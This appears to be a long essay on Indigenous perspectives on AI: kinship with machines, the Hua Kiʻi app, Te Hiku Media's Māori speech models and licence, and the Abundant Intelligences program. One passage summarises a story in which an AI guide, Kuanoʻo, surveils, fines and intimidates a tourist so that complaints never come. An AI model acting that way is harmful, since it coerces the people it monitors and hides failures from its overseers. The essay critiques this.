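The Shawnee philosopher Thomas Norton-Smith holds that people construct worlds by sorting and ordering what they experience, and that there is more than one well-made, actual world (Whitt 2012, reviewing his book *The Dance of Person and Place*). In a typical American Indian world, he says, human and non-human persons have obligations to one another. Truth there belongs to practices more than to statements, and a practice is true to the extent that it achieves its goal respectfully. A sceptic who calls non-human personhood a projection is therefore judging one world by the standards of another.

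That is a good defence against the charge of superstition, but it helps less in an argument with a mining company. If there are several well-made worlds, the company can say it lives in one where copper is only copper. Norton-Smith has standards for what counts as well made, so he doesn't have to accept every company's version, but the company's engineers also have a long record of practices that achieve their goals. The two sides would then be back to their original dispute about whether those goals were respectful.

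Lee Hester, a Choctaw philosopher whose work appears on a University of Alberta page, claims less than Watts. Hester compares knowledge to a map that traces a person's own path through life. People who don't claim to have the correct map can accept that others have maps as good, or as bad, as their own, and they can "learn much even if" they "believe little". A roboticist who doubts that stones have spirits could still learn from people who have lived beside a river for centuries and know what happens when someone digs it up. A reader can't fully accept both Hester's modesty and Watts's certainty.

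People who judge by sentience also risk projection, because they have to infer an animal's feelings from its behaviour and have often got this wrong, but they can at least run another experiment. A community can compare what it believes a buffalo or an eel needs with what happens to the herd or the catch, but no experiment would show that a stone was unwilling to become a processor.

Protocol provides a different safeguard because it is demanding. People who invent a stone's wishes to suit themselves have little reason to invent one that requires years of apprenticeship, a gift at every step and a search for another place when the willows run low. A company could hire a consultant to report that the mountain was willing to help, but under Kite's procedure it would still owe the wages and the repair.

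## Is an AI system itself to be treated as a relation?

Kite's building procedure would bind a computer company even if the finished AI had no standing of its own. Whether it has such standing is a separate question, which the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group calls central to the workshops. The group asks whether AI systems should have a place in a community's existing circle of relationships and, if so, how people might bring them in.

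The question came from "Making Kin with the Machines", the 2018 essay in which Lewis and colleagues responded to Joi Ito. Ito had proposed "extended intelligence" and repeated the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about treating people as tools. Lewis and colleagues found this too narrow because it still put humans at the centre. They proposed an extended "circle of relationships" with room for robot dogs, AI of every strength, and network daemons, the small programs that run in the background of a computer. Membership can't depend on having feelings, since hardly anyone thinks that a program for delivering email has them.

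### The Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota arguments

Arista's Hawaiian argument relies on *pono*, meaning what is correct, balanced and beneficial. Pono is also a measure by which quality of life "can only be assessed through the health of land and people", so a gain for one party at the expense of its relationships doesn't count. Arista combines this with *mana*, here the power that people and AI exchange. Imagining AI as a tool or a slave adds to the mana and wealth of its developers. Arista thinks this one-sidedness upsets the balance among humans and between humans and AI, and threatens what the earth can sustain.

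Someone who thinks AI has no inner life could accept nearly all of that, because it is mostly about who gains power. Arista goes further, writing AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, to suggest that people treat AI like everything else that nourishes them. Land has fed Hawaiians for centuries, but AI has not yet nourished people in a comparable way.

Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, starts from *wahkohtowin*, the state of being related to others. The Cree language classes everything as animate or inanimate, with neither ranking higher. A record player is animate but a record is not, and certain toys are animate only while a child plays with them. Everything in both categories has a place in the circle of kinship, so Pechawis doesn't have to decide which category an AI belongs to.

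Pechawis raised the idea of treating AI systems as relations in early 2018, at a dinner party of mostly Native friends from several nations. Most of them opposed it, some vehemently. Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge keeper, immediately considered how one would address an AI: *nisîmis* for a younger brother or sister, *nimis* for an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one into his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", and pointed out that most people would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild. He also expected many Cree people to refuse flatly, and Pechawis agreed.

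Pechawis was writing partly about a future in which AIs are conscious, and had a practical reason for befriending them. Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of the population in Canada and 2 per cent in the United States, so even in the best case they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. They might still influence the rest by teaching curious AIs their languages and perhaps inviting some to ceremonies. The plan assumes that an AI can choose its own values after its makers have finished with it.

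Kite's Lakota argument depends on *wakȟáŋ*, "that which cannot be understood". In Lakota cosmology, a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives beings their breath and spirit. People can draw spirits out and even bribe them, but can't create them. In this view, a machine couldn't get its spirit from an engineer or by waking up on its own, as machines do in science fiction. Kite asks instead whether machines already contain spirits that an outside force gave them, a question that a higher score on an intelligence test wouldn't help to answer.

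Kite also describes the *huŋká*, a ceremony in which two people become relatives. It is for humans, but Kite takes from it that every relationship needs reciprocity. An ethnographer Kite quotes says that anyone considering the ceremony should first ask whether they can provide the feasts, and should give away everything they own. By that standard, calling a machine a cousin is easier than meeting the obligations of kinship.

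### From tool to slave

All three arguments support the claim that people who treat AI only as a tool risk becoming masters of a slave. The working group repeated the warning in 2020, calling this the worst result of seeing AI through "a Western techno-utilitarian lens".

Part of the argument concerns the people or things being used. Kite quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr.: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine". Deloria says this requires only enough brute force. Kite argues that considering any non-human entity unworthy of a relationship leads to slavery. The danger is that powerful people then decide who counts as non-human. Lewis and colleagues write from experience, because they belong to peoples whom scientists and preachers declared non-human.

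They also write that inventing reasons to treat human-like beings as slaves debases every human relationship it touches, including the master's own. This could be true even if the AI feels nothing. Kant similarly thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

The evidence for this part is the history of slavery and colonisation, which is not a close match because slaveholders brutalised people who suffered and resisted, while closing a spreadsheet harms no one in that way. The comparison is more plausible for a machine that talks like a person. Researchers could test it, for example by checking whether people who snap at a voice assistant become ruder to shop staff, but the essay contains no such evidence.

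Kite objects to using things without obligation, not to using them at all. For example, Kite describes a sweat lodge as a tool, and its builders still owe something for the willow.

### A helper, a gift, an eel or a puppet

The *skabe*, the Anishinaabe ceremonial helper, was the workshops' best-known attempt at a role for AI between slave and tyrant. Participants described the helper in slightly different ways. In the notes from the first day, the helper is "unobtrusive". Lewis adds that the helper is generous and not invisible, and Scott Benesiinaabandan calls the helper the most important person in a ceremony. Benesiinaabandan also imagined an AI helper doing jobs such as searching old texts for people learning the Anishinaabe language and using drones to watch over the community's land and water.

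A human helper can presumably leave when the work is done, but an AI can't. So unless people owe the AI something in return, "helper" is only a kinder word for "slave". Lewis mentions such obligations but doesn't list them.

Benesiinaabandan's short story for the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's collection suggests that an AI could instead be a gift. A boy whose village is dying of a sickness has to wrestle an Old Lady for a device that can cure it. He loses twice, collapses in the third contest, and wakes up wearing her quilled bag with the device inside. The device is a computer that sits against the wearer's cheek and runs on their DNA. The group's introduction to the story describes the AI as a gift from "the great mystery". Someone who receives a gift owes thanks to the giver and should look after the gift, but needn't treat it as a relation.

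In Michelle Lee Brown's first design for an eel AI, the system is almost literally kin to its human partner. Its casing contains kelp and mineral remains of the partner's ancestor. The eel gathers information from algae, plankton and fish, then slides into the partner's arm to pass on what it has learned, and draws nutrients and an electrical charge in return. It isn't meant to last indefinitely, and the partner will one day become part of an eel too. Brown is unusually clear that the human owes the eel food and, eventually, their body.

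Keoni Mahelona, who quoted the description of AI as a puppet, said that for this to change, an AI would have to care for the poor without anyone forcing it to. Mahelona compares this to the difference between having to pay taxes and enjoying paying them because they fund health care and conservation. The test is demanding, and it is hard to run because a model trained to be charitable might act the same way whether or not it cared.

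But Mahelona also defends personification. He says his people personified land and water because it helped them stay respectful and responsible towards their surroundings. That gives a sceptic a reason to use kinship language for AI, if it has the same effect on how people behave.

The first day's notes also include the suggestions that AI "doesn't have to be a person" and that it is comparable to painting, sculpture or dance. The second guideline is compatible with most of these views, but not with the view of most of Pechawis's dinner guests, who didn't want AI in the circle.

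### Does an AI have needs?

Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, thinks an AI system should be treated as a relation. In "Gifts of Dentalium and Fire", Cordes argues that trust and care have to go both ways, and says AIs need good data, security, a comfortable temperature and "capacity for fulfillment".

Cordes calls the first of these a data diet. An AI that helps decide on loans needs financial data, but a borrower's race, weight, height and education may be junk food that leads to biased lending. Too much data can also lead the system to find connections that aren't real. The data should be up to date, its creators and stewards should receive proper compensation, and somebody has to protect the system against intruders.

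An engineer who regards AI as just a tool could agree with nearly all of this. A car needs oil in the same sense, because its owner can't use it without oil. When a lending system gets bad data, it harms borrowers rather than the system. Only "fulfillment" suggests that the AI has interests of its own, and Cordes doesn't explain what would fulfil it. Leaving race out of the AI's diet also won't prevent bias if postcodes reveal much the same information, and an auditor may need the data on race to detect the problem.

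The essay's illustration, by Cordes and the artist Kari Noe, shows a dentalium necklace as a gift for AIs. Dentalium, a tusk-shaped shell, is the traditional currency of the Coquille. They give such necklaces at potlatch, which Cordes describes as both their banking system and their way of establishing relationships. Simulated fluid flows through each shell so that an AI can release its "stories/data/dreams". Cordes acknowledges that this follows human rules for giving gifts. The gift may do more for the giver than for the AI, because the giver has publicly acknowledged a relationship and can expect to be asked how well they are maintaining it.

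Cordes still recognizes that technology can do harm as well as good. The essay opens with a legend in which animals carry fire bit by bit into a cold, dark world, blackening their noses and hooves. The fire warms everyone and then spreads disease.

### Human relatives first

Two years later, Arista qualified the 2018 essay in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's collection, writing that it would be "remiss" to argue for kinship with AI while neglecting relationships within Indigenous communities. Many Hawaiians feel orphaned by the loss of their language and have to describe that loss in a foreign one. No educational path combines customary training with computing, so Arista sees building good relations between developers and knowledge keepers as the most pressing task. Otherwise, people who know how to code but not how to handle the knowledge may bypass a community's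 rules about who can pass it on.

People learn how to treat relatives by having them, so a community whose own protocols have broken down has little to draw on in treating an AI system as a relation.

The organisers' note about elders who talk only to non-human surrogates begins "If we treat AI like a system, it may dehumanize us". The writer was worried about people treating AI as a system, although the note can look like a warning against too much kinship with it, and added that people also had to reconcile this with reverence for the non-human. Neither attitude protects an elder unless people still visit her. A family could install a system in a grandmother's kitchen and stop visiting, and a family that thought of the AI as a relation could do the same, telling itself that she had company.

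People can also become attached to machines without taking on any of the duties that Kite or Cordes has in mind. Before the first workshop, for example, one participant, Meredith Coleman, wrote about funerals for army robots and people's emotional response to that week's news that the Mars rover Opportunity had "died". Coleman was encouraged that people could still care so much.

### Does the word "kin" flatter the companies?

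After the dinner party, one of Pechawis's guests emailed to advise caution, because "AI has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis accepted that the fear was well grounded, but replied that people should imagine their relationships with AI "based not on fear but on love". This doesn't really answer the guest, who was worried about the people who own the technology.

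The guest's worry extends to companies that sell chatbots as companions, which would benefit if kinship language made customers feel guilty about cancelling. Such language could also make a product seem more respectable even if its maker had taken data without permission and bought metal from a mine that poisoned a river.

Lewis and colleagues have a better reply than Pechawis's, because in their essay kinship carries obligations. They quote Deloria's view that respect requires self-discipline towards other forms of life and agreements with them on mutually acceptable terms. Kite adds that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. A company that wanted its product to count as kin would have to accept all of this. That should satisfy a careful reader of the essay, but it won't stop a company from using the word "kin" in its marketing without accepting the obligations.

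Treating an AI system as a relation does not imply trusting it. Pechawis expects an AI that runs killing machines to be profoundly different from one that manages a power grid. Hēmi Whaanga's essay in the 2020 collection considers whether AI is "the new colonizer", a question from another Māori scholar, Rangi Matamua. Whaanga leaves the question open.

Some critics would rather have less computing than computers that behave better. In a 2024 piece for Abundant Intelligences, Lewis, Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez of Concordia University reply that they and these critics "all point in the same direction", towards just and sustainable ways of building such systems. Their reply takes for granted that people will build these systems, but the critics doubt that people should build many of them at all.

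A different criticism is that kinship language confuses respect for materials with a claim about minds. The copper in a data centre could have been used in a kettle instead, so whatever people owe the copper is no evidence that a chatbot thinks. Kite doesn't claim that it is, and leaves open whether machines contain spirits. But the essay's introduction encourages the confusion by giving machines' "increasing levels of sentient-like behaviour" as a reason to find them a place among kin. If the materials are the reason, a pocket calculator qualifies as much as a chatbot does. Including the chatbot but not the calculator because of how it behaves requires a premise about minds, which Kite's discussion of stones can't provide.

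### Consciousness, rights and blame

The kinship claim doesn't imply that AI is conscious. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AIs with full human intelligence were a long way off, and conscious machines even further, because nobody understands consciousness. The first judgement is now more dated than the second. They also quote a story by the Ojibway writer Drew Hayden Taylor in which the speaker claims to be conscious "just like your bed" and "your bike". Consciousness in that sense applies to everything, so it doesn't set AI apart.

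Proof that an AI was conscious also wouldn't automatically make it kin, because Goulet's proviso would still apply and making a huŋká would still require a ceremony. Someone who believes AIs can suffer may therefore find kinship too weak a protection, since a community could give a suffering AI a very low place.

The working group is open to AI systems having rights but doesn't name any. Under its fourth guideline, Indigenous protocol should guide "the use, role and rights of AI entities in society". Kinship creates different duties towards different relatives, so an AI relation wouldn't automatically get a vote or a right to stay switched on. Kite's procedure has builders plan for the computer's death, though they would have to end it properly and couldn't simply throw it away.

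Treating an AI system as kin also doesn't transfer blame from people to the machine. Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani told the first workshop that a maker's faults go into the program along with the minerals. Joel Davison, a Gadigal and Dunghutti engineer, described a secret list kept by police in New South Wales of about 1,800 people they thought likely to offend. About 55 per cent were Aboriginal, though Indigenous people are 3 per cent of Australia's population, and the youngest was nine. Davison took the list to be the work of a machine-learning system, and argued that presenting it as a machine's analysis gave old prejudices new authority. Presenting it as the judgement of a respected relative could be worse, and the people who chose the data and acted on the list would still have to answer for it.

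### Chatbots and agents

In 2019 the participants considered voice assistants, image recognition and imagined future minds. People now hold long conversations with chatbots and give whole projects to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. In their 2024 paper for Abundant Intelligences, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez argue that growing autonomy makes it more urgent to work out how such systems fit among other beings. They also reject a common definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, because it treats intelligence as something an individual has. In their view, an agent always enters a web of existing relationships, and nobody can understand its intelligence apart from those relationships.

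Their approach suits agents quite well, since what an agent does depends heavily on who gave it the task and what it can access. But the approach also makes it harder to say which thing is the relation. Goulet's terms refer to a particular brother or sister, older or younger than the speaker. A commercial chatbot is a model that a company runs in many copies at once and later replaces. The younger sibling might be the model, the copy answering one person, or a conversation that ends when that person closes the window. Lewis avoided the problem in "Quartet" by giving each child AIs that grow up only with that child.

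Reciprocity with an AI system is also harder when a company runs it. A grandmother who tells a chatbot a family story may be giving the story to the company, which can keep the conversation if its terms allow. In 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council warned of the same loss of control when models are released openly.

For agents, the skabe may be a more useful model than the sibling. A community using this model could give an agent one job for one occasion, have someone watch how it behaves, and thank it at the end. Just as a good helper at a ceremony doesn't go through the other rooms of the house, an agent with a job in one part of an archive shouldn't open the rest.

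## What happened when participants built software under their own protocols?

Six participants in the second Honolulu workshop spent their week building Hua Kiʻi, an app that shows the Hawaiian word for an object the user photographs. The team consisted of two Hawaiians, Noelani Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nahuewai; Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist; Joel Davison, a Gadigal and Dunghutti engineer; Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist; and Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow project manager. When they introduced themselves, they found that all six were already working to revive their peoples' languages, so they decided to make a tool for that. They describe the work, including its compromises, in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's collection.

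### Choosing a language and a name

The team considered Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne, but chose Hawaiian because they were guests on Hawaiian land and wanted to show respect and give something back. Hawaiian was also convenient, since the team had two fluent speakers and several online dictionaries. Following protocol was easy here, so the case doesn't show what they would have done if none of them had spoken their hosts' language.

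Arista and Nahuewai were used to working on such projects as "cultural consultants", which in their experience often meant vouching for the authenticity of a product that used Hawaiian aesthetics to make money. This time they took part from the first brainstorming session to the end. They helped choose the project, told Davison what they wanted on the screen, and compiled the dictionary with Moses. Michael Running Wolf connected the parts, and Caroline Running Wolf ran daily meetings and made sure the team recorded its decisions.

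Nahuewai came up with the name, and the team agreed on it after discussion. *Hua* is short for the Hawaiian term for a word and *kiʻi* means an image, so even a beginner can read the name as a description. *Hua* also means fruit and *kiʻi* can mean to pick, so the name also compares the language to ripe fruit that will fall and go to waste unless people pick it. Arista explains that Hawaiians name a project or a piece of software as carefully as they name a child, because a name can shape what its bearer becomes.

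### From a photograph to a Hawaiian word

The team wanted to train its own image recogniser, but that takes hundreds of pictures of each object. They spent an afternoon comparing ready-made ones, all of which worked in English. One with a thousand labels could identify a dog's breed but couldn't label it simply as "dog", and a week was too short to translate all its subcategories. They settled on MobileNet, a compact recogniser that can detect up to 90 kinds of object. Other developers had trained it on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of labelled photographs.

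The app works in four steps:

1. The user opens a web page on a phone and takes a photograph, which the phone sends to a server.
2. MobileNet picks out an object and returns its English label, such as "fire hydrant".
3. The software looks up that label in a table with a Hawaiian term beside each English one.
4. The phone shows the Hawaiian term, in this case *paipu kinai ahi*.

Moses wrote a program that filled in most of the table from an online Hawaiian dictionary. Arista and Nahuewai corrected its mistakes and supplied the missing words. For Cheyenne, another program found the five most likely dictionary entries for each label, for a speaker to check. The team had time to finish only the Hawaiian. Davison used icons for the instructions so that learners wouldn't have to read English.

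Arista and Nahuewai disagreed about the Hawaiian word for "backpack", so they asked other speakers on Facebook, but "they just got more words", as Moses recalled in Dragonfly Data Science's *Documenting indigenous perspectives on AI* (2019). People from Maui and the island of Hawaiʻi, in the east, favoured one set of terms, and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi, in the west, favoured another. This variation is information about the language that a table with one Hawaiian term per label cannot record.

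The team planned to let users vote for the words they preferred and suggest others. Voting would tend to favour words used on Oʻahu, where most of Hawaiʻi's people live. The team also wanted the app to use the phone's location. For "backpack", this would work better than voting, at least for people at home.

Other words didn't fit the table for different reasons. Hawaiian had no word for a ski, so somebody would have to invent one. Michael Running Wolf told the group that a Cheyenne smoking pipe has one name when assembled and another when taken apart for storage. To choose the right name, the software would need to recognise whether the pipe was assembled.

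Objects with no label are a bigger problem. COCO's categories include parking meters and toasters, but not taro, the plant at the centre of Hawaiian family history. In their plan for the suggestion box, the team gave the example of a user who explains that *ʻapu* applies only to half a coconut used as a vessel. MobileNet could at best label it a cup or a bowl. If the software then stored *ʻapu* under "cup", it would also offer the word for coffee mugs.

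The team wrote that without the time and money to train their own model, they could not avoid building "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". They quoted the poet Audre Lorde's warning that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house, but went ahead because they felt they owed the work to their elders.

### What did following protocol change?

Protocol affected what the team built and who made the decisions. Knowledge keepers helped decide that the product should be a language tool, then chose its name and approved its words. The categories came from the COCO image dataset, whose labellers had drawn them up years earlier for other purposes, so protocol didn't affect them. The team independently arrived at much the same technical design as Kupu, an existing Māori app. They welcomed this as evidence that other communities could build such tools too, but it also suggests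 that their protocols had little influence on the architecture.

Having Arista and Nahuewai in charge of the words still helped a good deal. A company could have combined the same recogniser and online dictionary without consulting any Hawaiians, and published the errors that the two of them removed. The team reported no figures on how often the finished app named objects correctly, and no trial with learners.

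Arista thinks even a correct word list is not enough. Mary Kawena Pukui, who compiled Hawaiian dictionaries in the twentieth century, used to say that people could master the grammar and a large vocabulary and still fail to recognise words "sweetly spoken and sourly meant". Arista would like to extend Pukui's work into a lexicon that records such uses and follows Hawaiian principles of organisation. An image recogniser with categories from that lexicon would be more than a veneer, but someone would have to collect and label all the pictures.

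### Kuanoʻo and the tourist

Before they settled on Hua Kiʻi, the six imagined a much more ambitious project, a headset that would detect its wearer's location and offer Hawaiian stories and knowledge about that piece of land. They called it Kuanoʻo, which means thoughtful or comprehending. Michael Running Wolf imagines what a government might do with it in "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", his story about a sovereign Hawaiʻi with a compulsory AI guide.

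The main character is a retired American marketing executive who was once stationed in Hawaiʻi with the US Army. He has to wear a headset to enter the country and pay for every five seconds of English he speaks in public. The AI guide, Kuanoʻo, looks up his driving record and his friendliness score, and doubles the fee because his name has come up in a police operation against illegal oil. When he insults her, his friendliness score drops from 3.4 to 3.32. Below 3.3, the state will fine and deport him. He can complain, but he would have to pay by the minute to talk to operators who speak Hawaiian. During a compulsory history lesson, Kuanoʻo shows him that his brain activity is too low.

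A Hawaiian government runs the system, which protects the language and teaches visitors that Americans stole the land, but Indigenous control isn't enough to make it good. Much of the story is a joke about role reversal. The tourist pays for using his own language and has to learn somebody else's history, a mild version of what colonial governments did to Indigenous peoples. Outrageous as this may seem for a man on holiday, it is worse for a child at school.

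A defender of the system could add that the traveler chose to come, that every country sets conditions of entry, and that the scoring makes him more polite. By the end of the flight he has greeted a Japanese couple in their preferred synthetic language. But the fees fall hardest on people with little money, and a person of Hawaiian descent who grew up in Nevada speaking only English would presumably arrive as a visitor and pay them too.

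The most worrying exchange is between Kuanoʻo and the ordinary software that gives the history lesson. Kuanoʻo boasts that she has interrupted the lesson for five years without a complaint, and the other program replies, "That's because they're scared of you". An official who looked only at complaints would conclude that the system was working well.

Control determines who has authority over a system, but the people it monitors also need a way to challenge it that they can afford and aren't afraid to use. The working group's guidelines only partly provide for this. They include reciprocity, but make a system accountable "first and foremost" to the Indigenous community, and the tourist in the story isn't a member. Running Wolf doesn't discuss whether the story's society is a good one. In the technical notes that follow, he treats Kuanoʻo as a goal and explains how communities can start collecting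 the recordings they would need. In 2019 he thought the only missing component was conversational AI, which now exists, at least in English.

### Did anyone continue Hua Kiʻi?

The project continued for a while on a small scale. *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, a set of instructions for a conference on language documentation, explains how to copy the app and replace the Hawaiian words in one file with words from another language, which takes almost no programming. Five members of the group also presented the app, which was still a prototype, at an online event in May 2021, according to CAIDA's *AI & Ethics* (2021).

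There appears to be no later version as of late 2026. The instructions make it easy for a community to produce its own app, but a Crow teacher who used them would be translating the same list of objects, which includes skis.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station where Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona work, has trained its own models. It began before the workshops, so they did not prompt the work. The station wanted software to transcribe its archive, which includes decades of interviews with elders. In 2018 it invited the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020)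 credits with making the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori possible.

Engineers usually judge such systems by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team changed to a newer type of model. In a 1,500-word interview, that would reduce the corrections from about 400 to 150. By May 2026 the system had reached 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026).

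Te Hiku's team doesn't release a new version just because its error rate is lower. One version tended to lose the text when a second person started talking. The engineers made extra training examples by joining recordings of different speakers, which mostly fixed the problem and lowered the error rate. But when the language specialists read the transcripts, they found that the new version no longer reliably handled the local accent. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* (forward) sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes produced *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

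Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the far north, and the team decided that it couldn't release a model that failed on their speech, whatever its average score. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech, which reduced the fault enough for release. Because they made both changes together, nobody can tell which one worked. They didn't delay release over a second new fault, confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word gave a grammatical sentence. The case shows a community obligation changing what a model does, something the Hua Kiʻi team had no time to attempt.

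### Who writes the test?

Te Hiku also made its own test. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed the quality of the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech benchmark covering about a hundred languages. It had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The sentences were translated from Wikipedia, and the translator had rendered "heavy traffic" with a word for something physically or emotionally heavy.

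Te Hiku's replacement, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers. Its most important part uses recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori with little English at home. The community wants learners to sound like these four. As Te Hiku's model improved on their speech, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech, which the team accepted. It also got steadily worse on the FLEURS benchmark, and a company relying on FLEURS would have seen this as failure.

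Accepting those losses is a debatable value judgement, because younger speakers are the most likely to use the software, but Te Hiku at least made it openly. Duncan and colleagues also admit that their benchmark leans towards the far north's dialect and includes more men than women. They keep the test data private to protect the community's control over it, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or check how Te Hiku's model compares with OpenAI's Whisper on the same recordings.

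The model has about 120 million parameters, compared with Whisper's 1.55 billion. Te Hiku trained it from scratch because the team felt obliged to use only data that people had given with proper permission.

### The terms of the licence

Te Hiku shares its material under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, which also covers the service that lets other developers use its speech tools. Those developers have to sign a binding agreement. Kukutai (2024) lists the forbidden uses, including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. A government that ran Kuanoʻo on Te Hiku's service would therefore break the licence.

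Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* leaves guardianship of the tools with Te Hiku and guardianship of each recording with whoever submitted it. That person or group decides whether Te Hiku may use the recording to improve the service, so the license restricts Te Hiku as well as its customers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, from June 2025, reports that people who contribute data to Te Hiku's models also keep ownership of it.

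Organisations that supply recordings can add their own conditions. When RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, provided archive material, it ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed. It also required a review of whether the tools had improved at handling dialects and transcribing names no longer in use (RNZ, 2024).

The licence binds only people who sign it. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory AI, describes how the community had to take explicit steps to keep companies away from the 2018 recordings. Large companies have still built models that transcribe Māori, and Te Hiku compares its results with transcripts from Whisper and a Meta model. But because the recordings were withheld, those companies have to work without Te Hiku's best data, and anyone who wants it has to negotiate.

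### Hawaiian, Cheyenne and Lakota

Te Hiku has since applied its method to Hawaiian. With several Hawaiian language organisations, it developed Lauleo, an app that records people reading words and phrases aloud. Most of the recordings came from a reading competition in February 2025 with about 1,200 participants, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025).

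ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, who helped design the first workshop, has also worked on Hawaiian speech recognition with Chaparala, Zarrella and other colleagues. *Mai Hoʻomāuna i ka ʻAi* (2024) describes their system, which combines Whisper with a separate language model trained on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text. Whisper produces several possible transcripts, and the language model helps select the one that reads most like Hawaiian. This led to a small but significant reduction in errors. Like Hua Kiʻi, the system adds Hawaiian to a model built by someone else, but here the Hawaiian layer can override that model's first choice. It also uses the language's huge written archive, which Arista calls its great advantage.

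Michael Running Wolf was an engineer on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, when he learned that fewer than ten people had built a reliable Māori speech recogniser. He told Voices of VR's *Using XR & AI to Reclaim and Preserve Indigenous Languages* that this inspired him to leave the company and work on Indigenous languages. He told Marketplace's *Preserving Indigenous cultures and languages with the help of AI* that his idea was for someone to put on a headset and speak Cheyenne, his mother's language, or Lakota, his father's. The team's first idea for Kuanoʻo was the same, except that it included fines.

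Michael and Caroline Running Wolf now work on this through First Languages AI Reality, which they founded with the machine-learning scientist Shawn Tsosie and the linguist Conor Quinn. Michael Running Wolf announced it in 2023. According to SSIR, he also co-founded IndigiGenius, which teaches AI and computing to Indigenous students.

Te Hiku's approach won't work for many of the languages the team cares about. Te Hiku gathered 300 hours of recorded speech from 2,500 people, an average of about seven minutes each. A language with twelve remaining speakers, most of them old, would need 25 hours from each, and someone would still have to transcribe the recordings. According to *First Languages AI Reality*, from Mila, the Montréal research institute that hosts the project, the team is looking for a method that needs far less data, starting with a few North American languages. Quinn designs short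 language courses that also serve as recording plans, so the same work produces both lessons and training data.

Mila gives no error rates or hours of speech for the project, so its progress is hard to compare with Te Hiku's. The two projects differ in their plans for sharing. Mila's team intends to release its tools as free, open-source software, while communities keep control of their languages and data. In its licence, Te Hiku warns that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools, so opening everything mainly helps others. A community could use the free tools and keep its recordings and finished model to itself, but it would need an engineer to run the tools, whereas a large company already has engineers and would need only the recordings.

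## What is Abundant Intelligences, and what has it produced?

Abundant Intelligences is a six-year program whose members want to start at a more basic level than the Hua Kiʻi team did, with the idea of intelligence itself. The Hua Kiʻi team had a week and had to match Hawaiian words to someone else's English categories. Jason Edward Lewis leads Abundant Intelligences with Hēmi Whaanga of Massey University in New Zealand. Suzanne Kite became a codirector in November 2025, according to Bard College. Many of the people who met in Honolulu helped write the proposal, and Te Hiku Media supports the work in New Zealand.

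Whaanga told OCAD University that "abundant" refers to practices of "regeneration, generosity and reciprocity", and to having many possible futures instead of one.

### Money, questions and timetable

Most of the program's money comes from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund. University of Hawaiʻi's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* puts the grant at 23 million Canadian dollars (about 17 million US dollars), while the fund's own announcement, *Indigenous-Led AI*, gives the amount as "more than $22 million". The announcement describes a team of 37 researchers and collaborators, most of them Indigenous, from eight universities and 12 community organisations. A Canadian research council added $2.5 million, and MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* records another $500,000.

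The program has three research questions:

1. How can existing computing methods fit into Indigenous knowledge systems?
2. How can people develop new computing practices, in Indigenous settings, that help those communities flourish?
3. How can the results guide AI in general towards a more humane future?

The work has three strands. All of them run for the full six years, but each leads for two, according to Abundant Intelligences:

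- **Integrations** (March 2023 to February 2025). Members work out how Indigenous knowledge and the methods of AI researchers can be combined.
- **Imaginaries** (March 2025 to February 2027). Communities and artists develop future imaginaries, which are pictures of the future that a group shares and uses to guide what it does now. The model is the Honolulu exercise of 2019.
- **Intelligences** (March 2027 to February 2029). Members take on technical problems and build prototypes.

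The technical problems include handling languages with little data, understanding stories, managing land, and modelling how people learn from those around them. Members also want to build groups of AI agents that set their goals by consensus and learn by watching each other.

### The Pods

Local groups called Pods do most of the research. Lewis, Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez named four of them in their 2024 paper for Abundant Intelligences:

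- **Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi**, at universities in Alberta and Ontario, works with Blackfoot (Niitsitapi) and Haudenosaunee stories in speech, song and poetry. Its members want AI systems to draw on these stories in making sense of the world, and plan to use the systems to animate virtual places.
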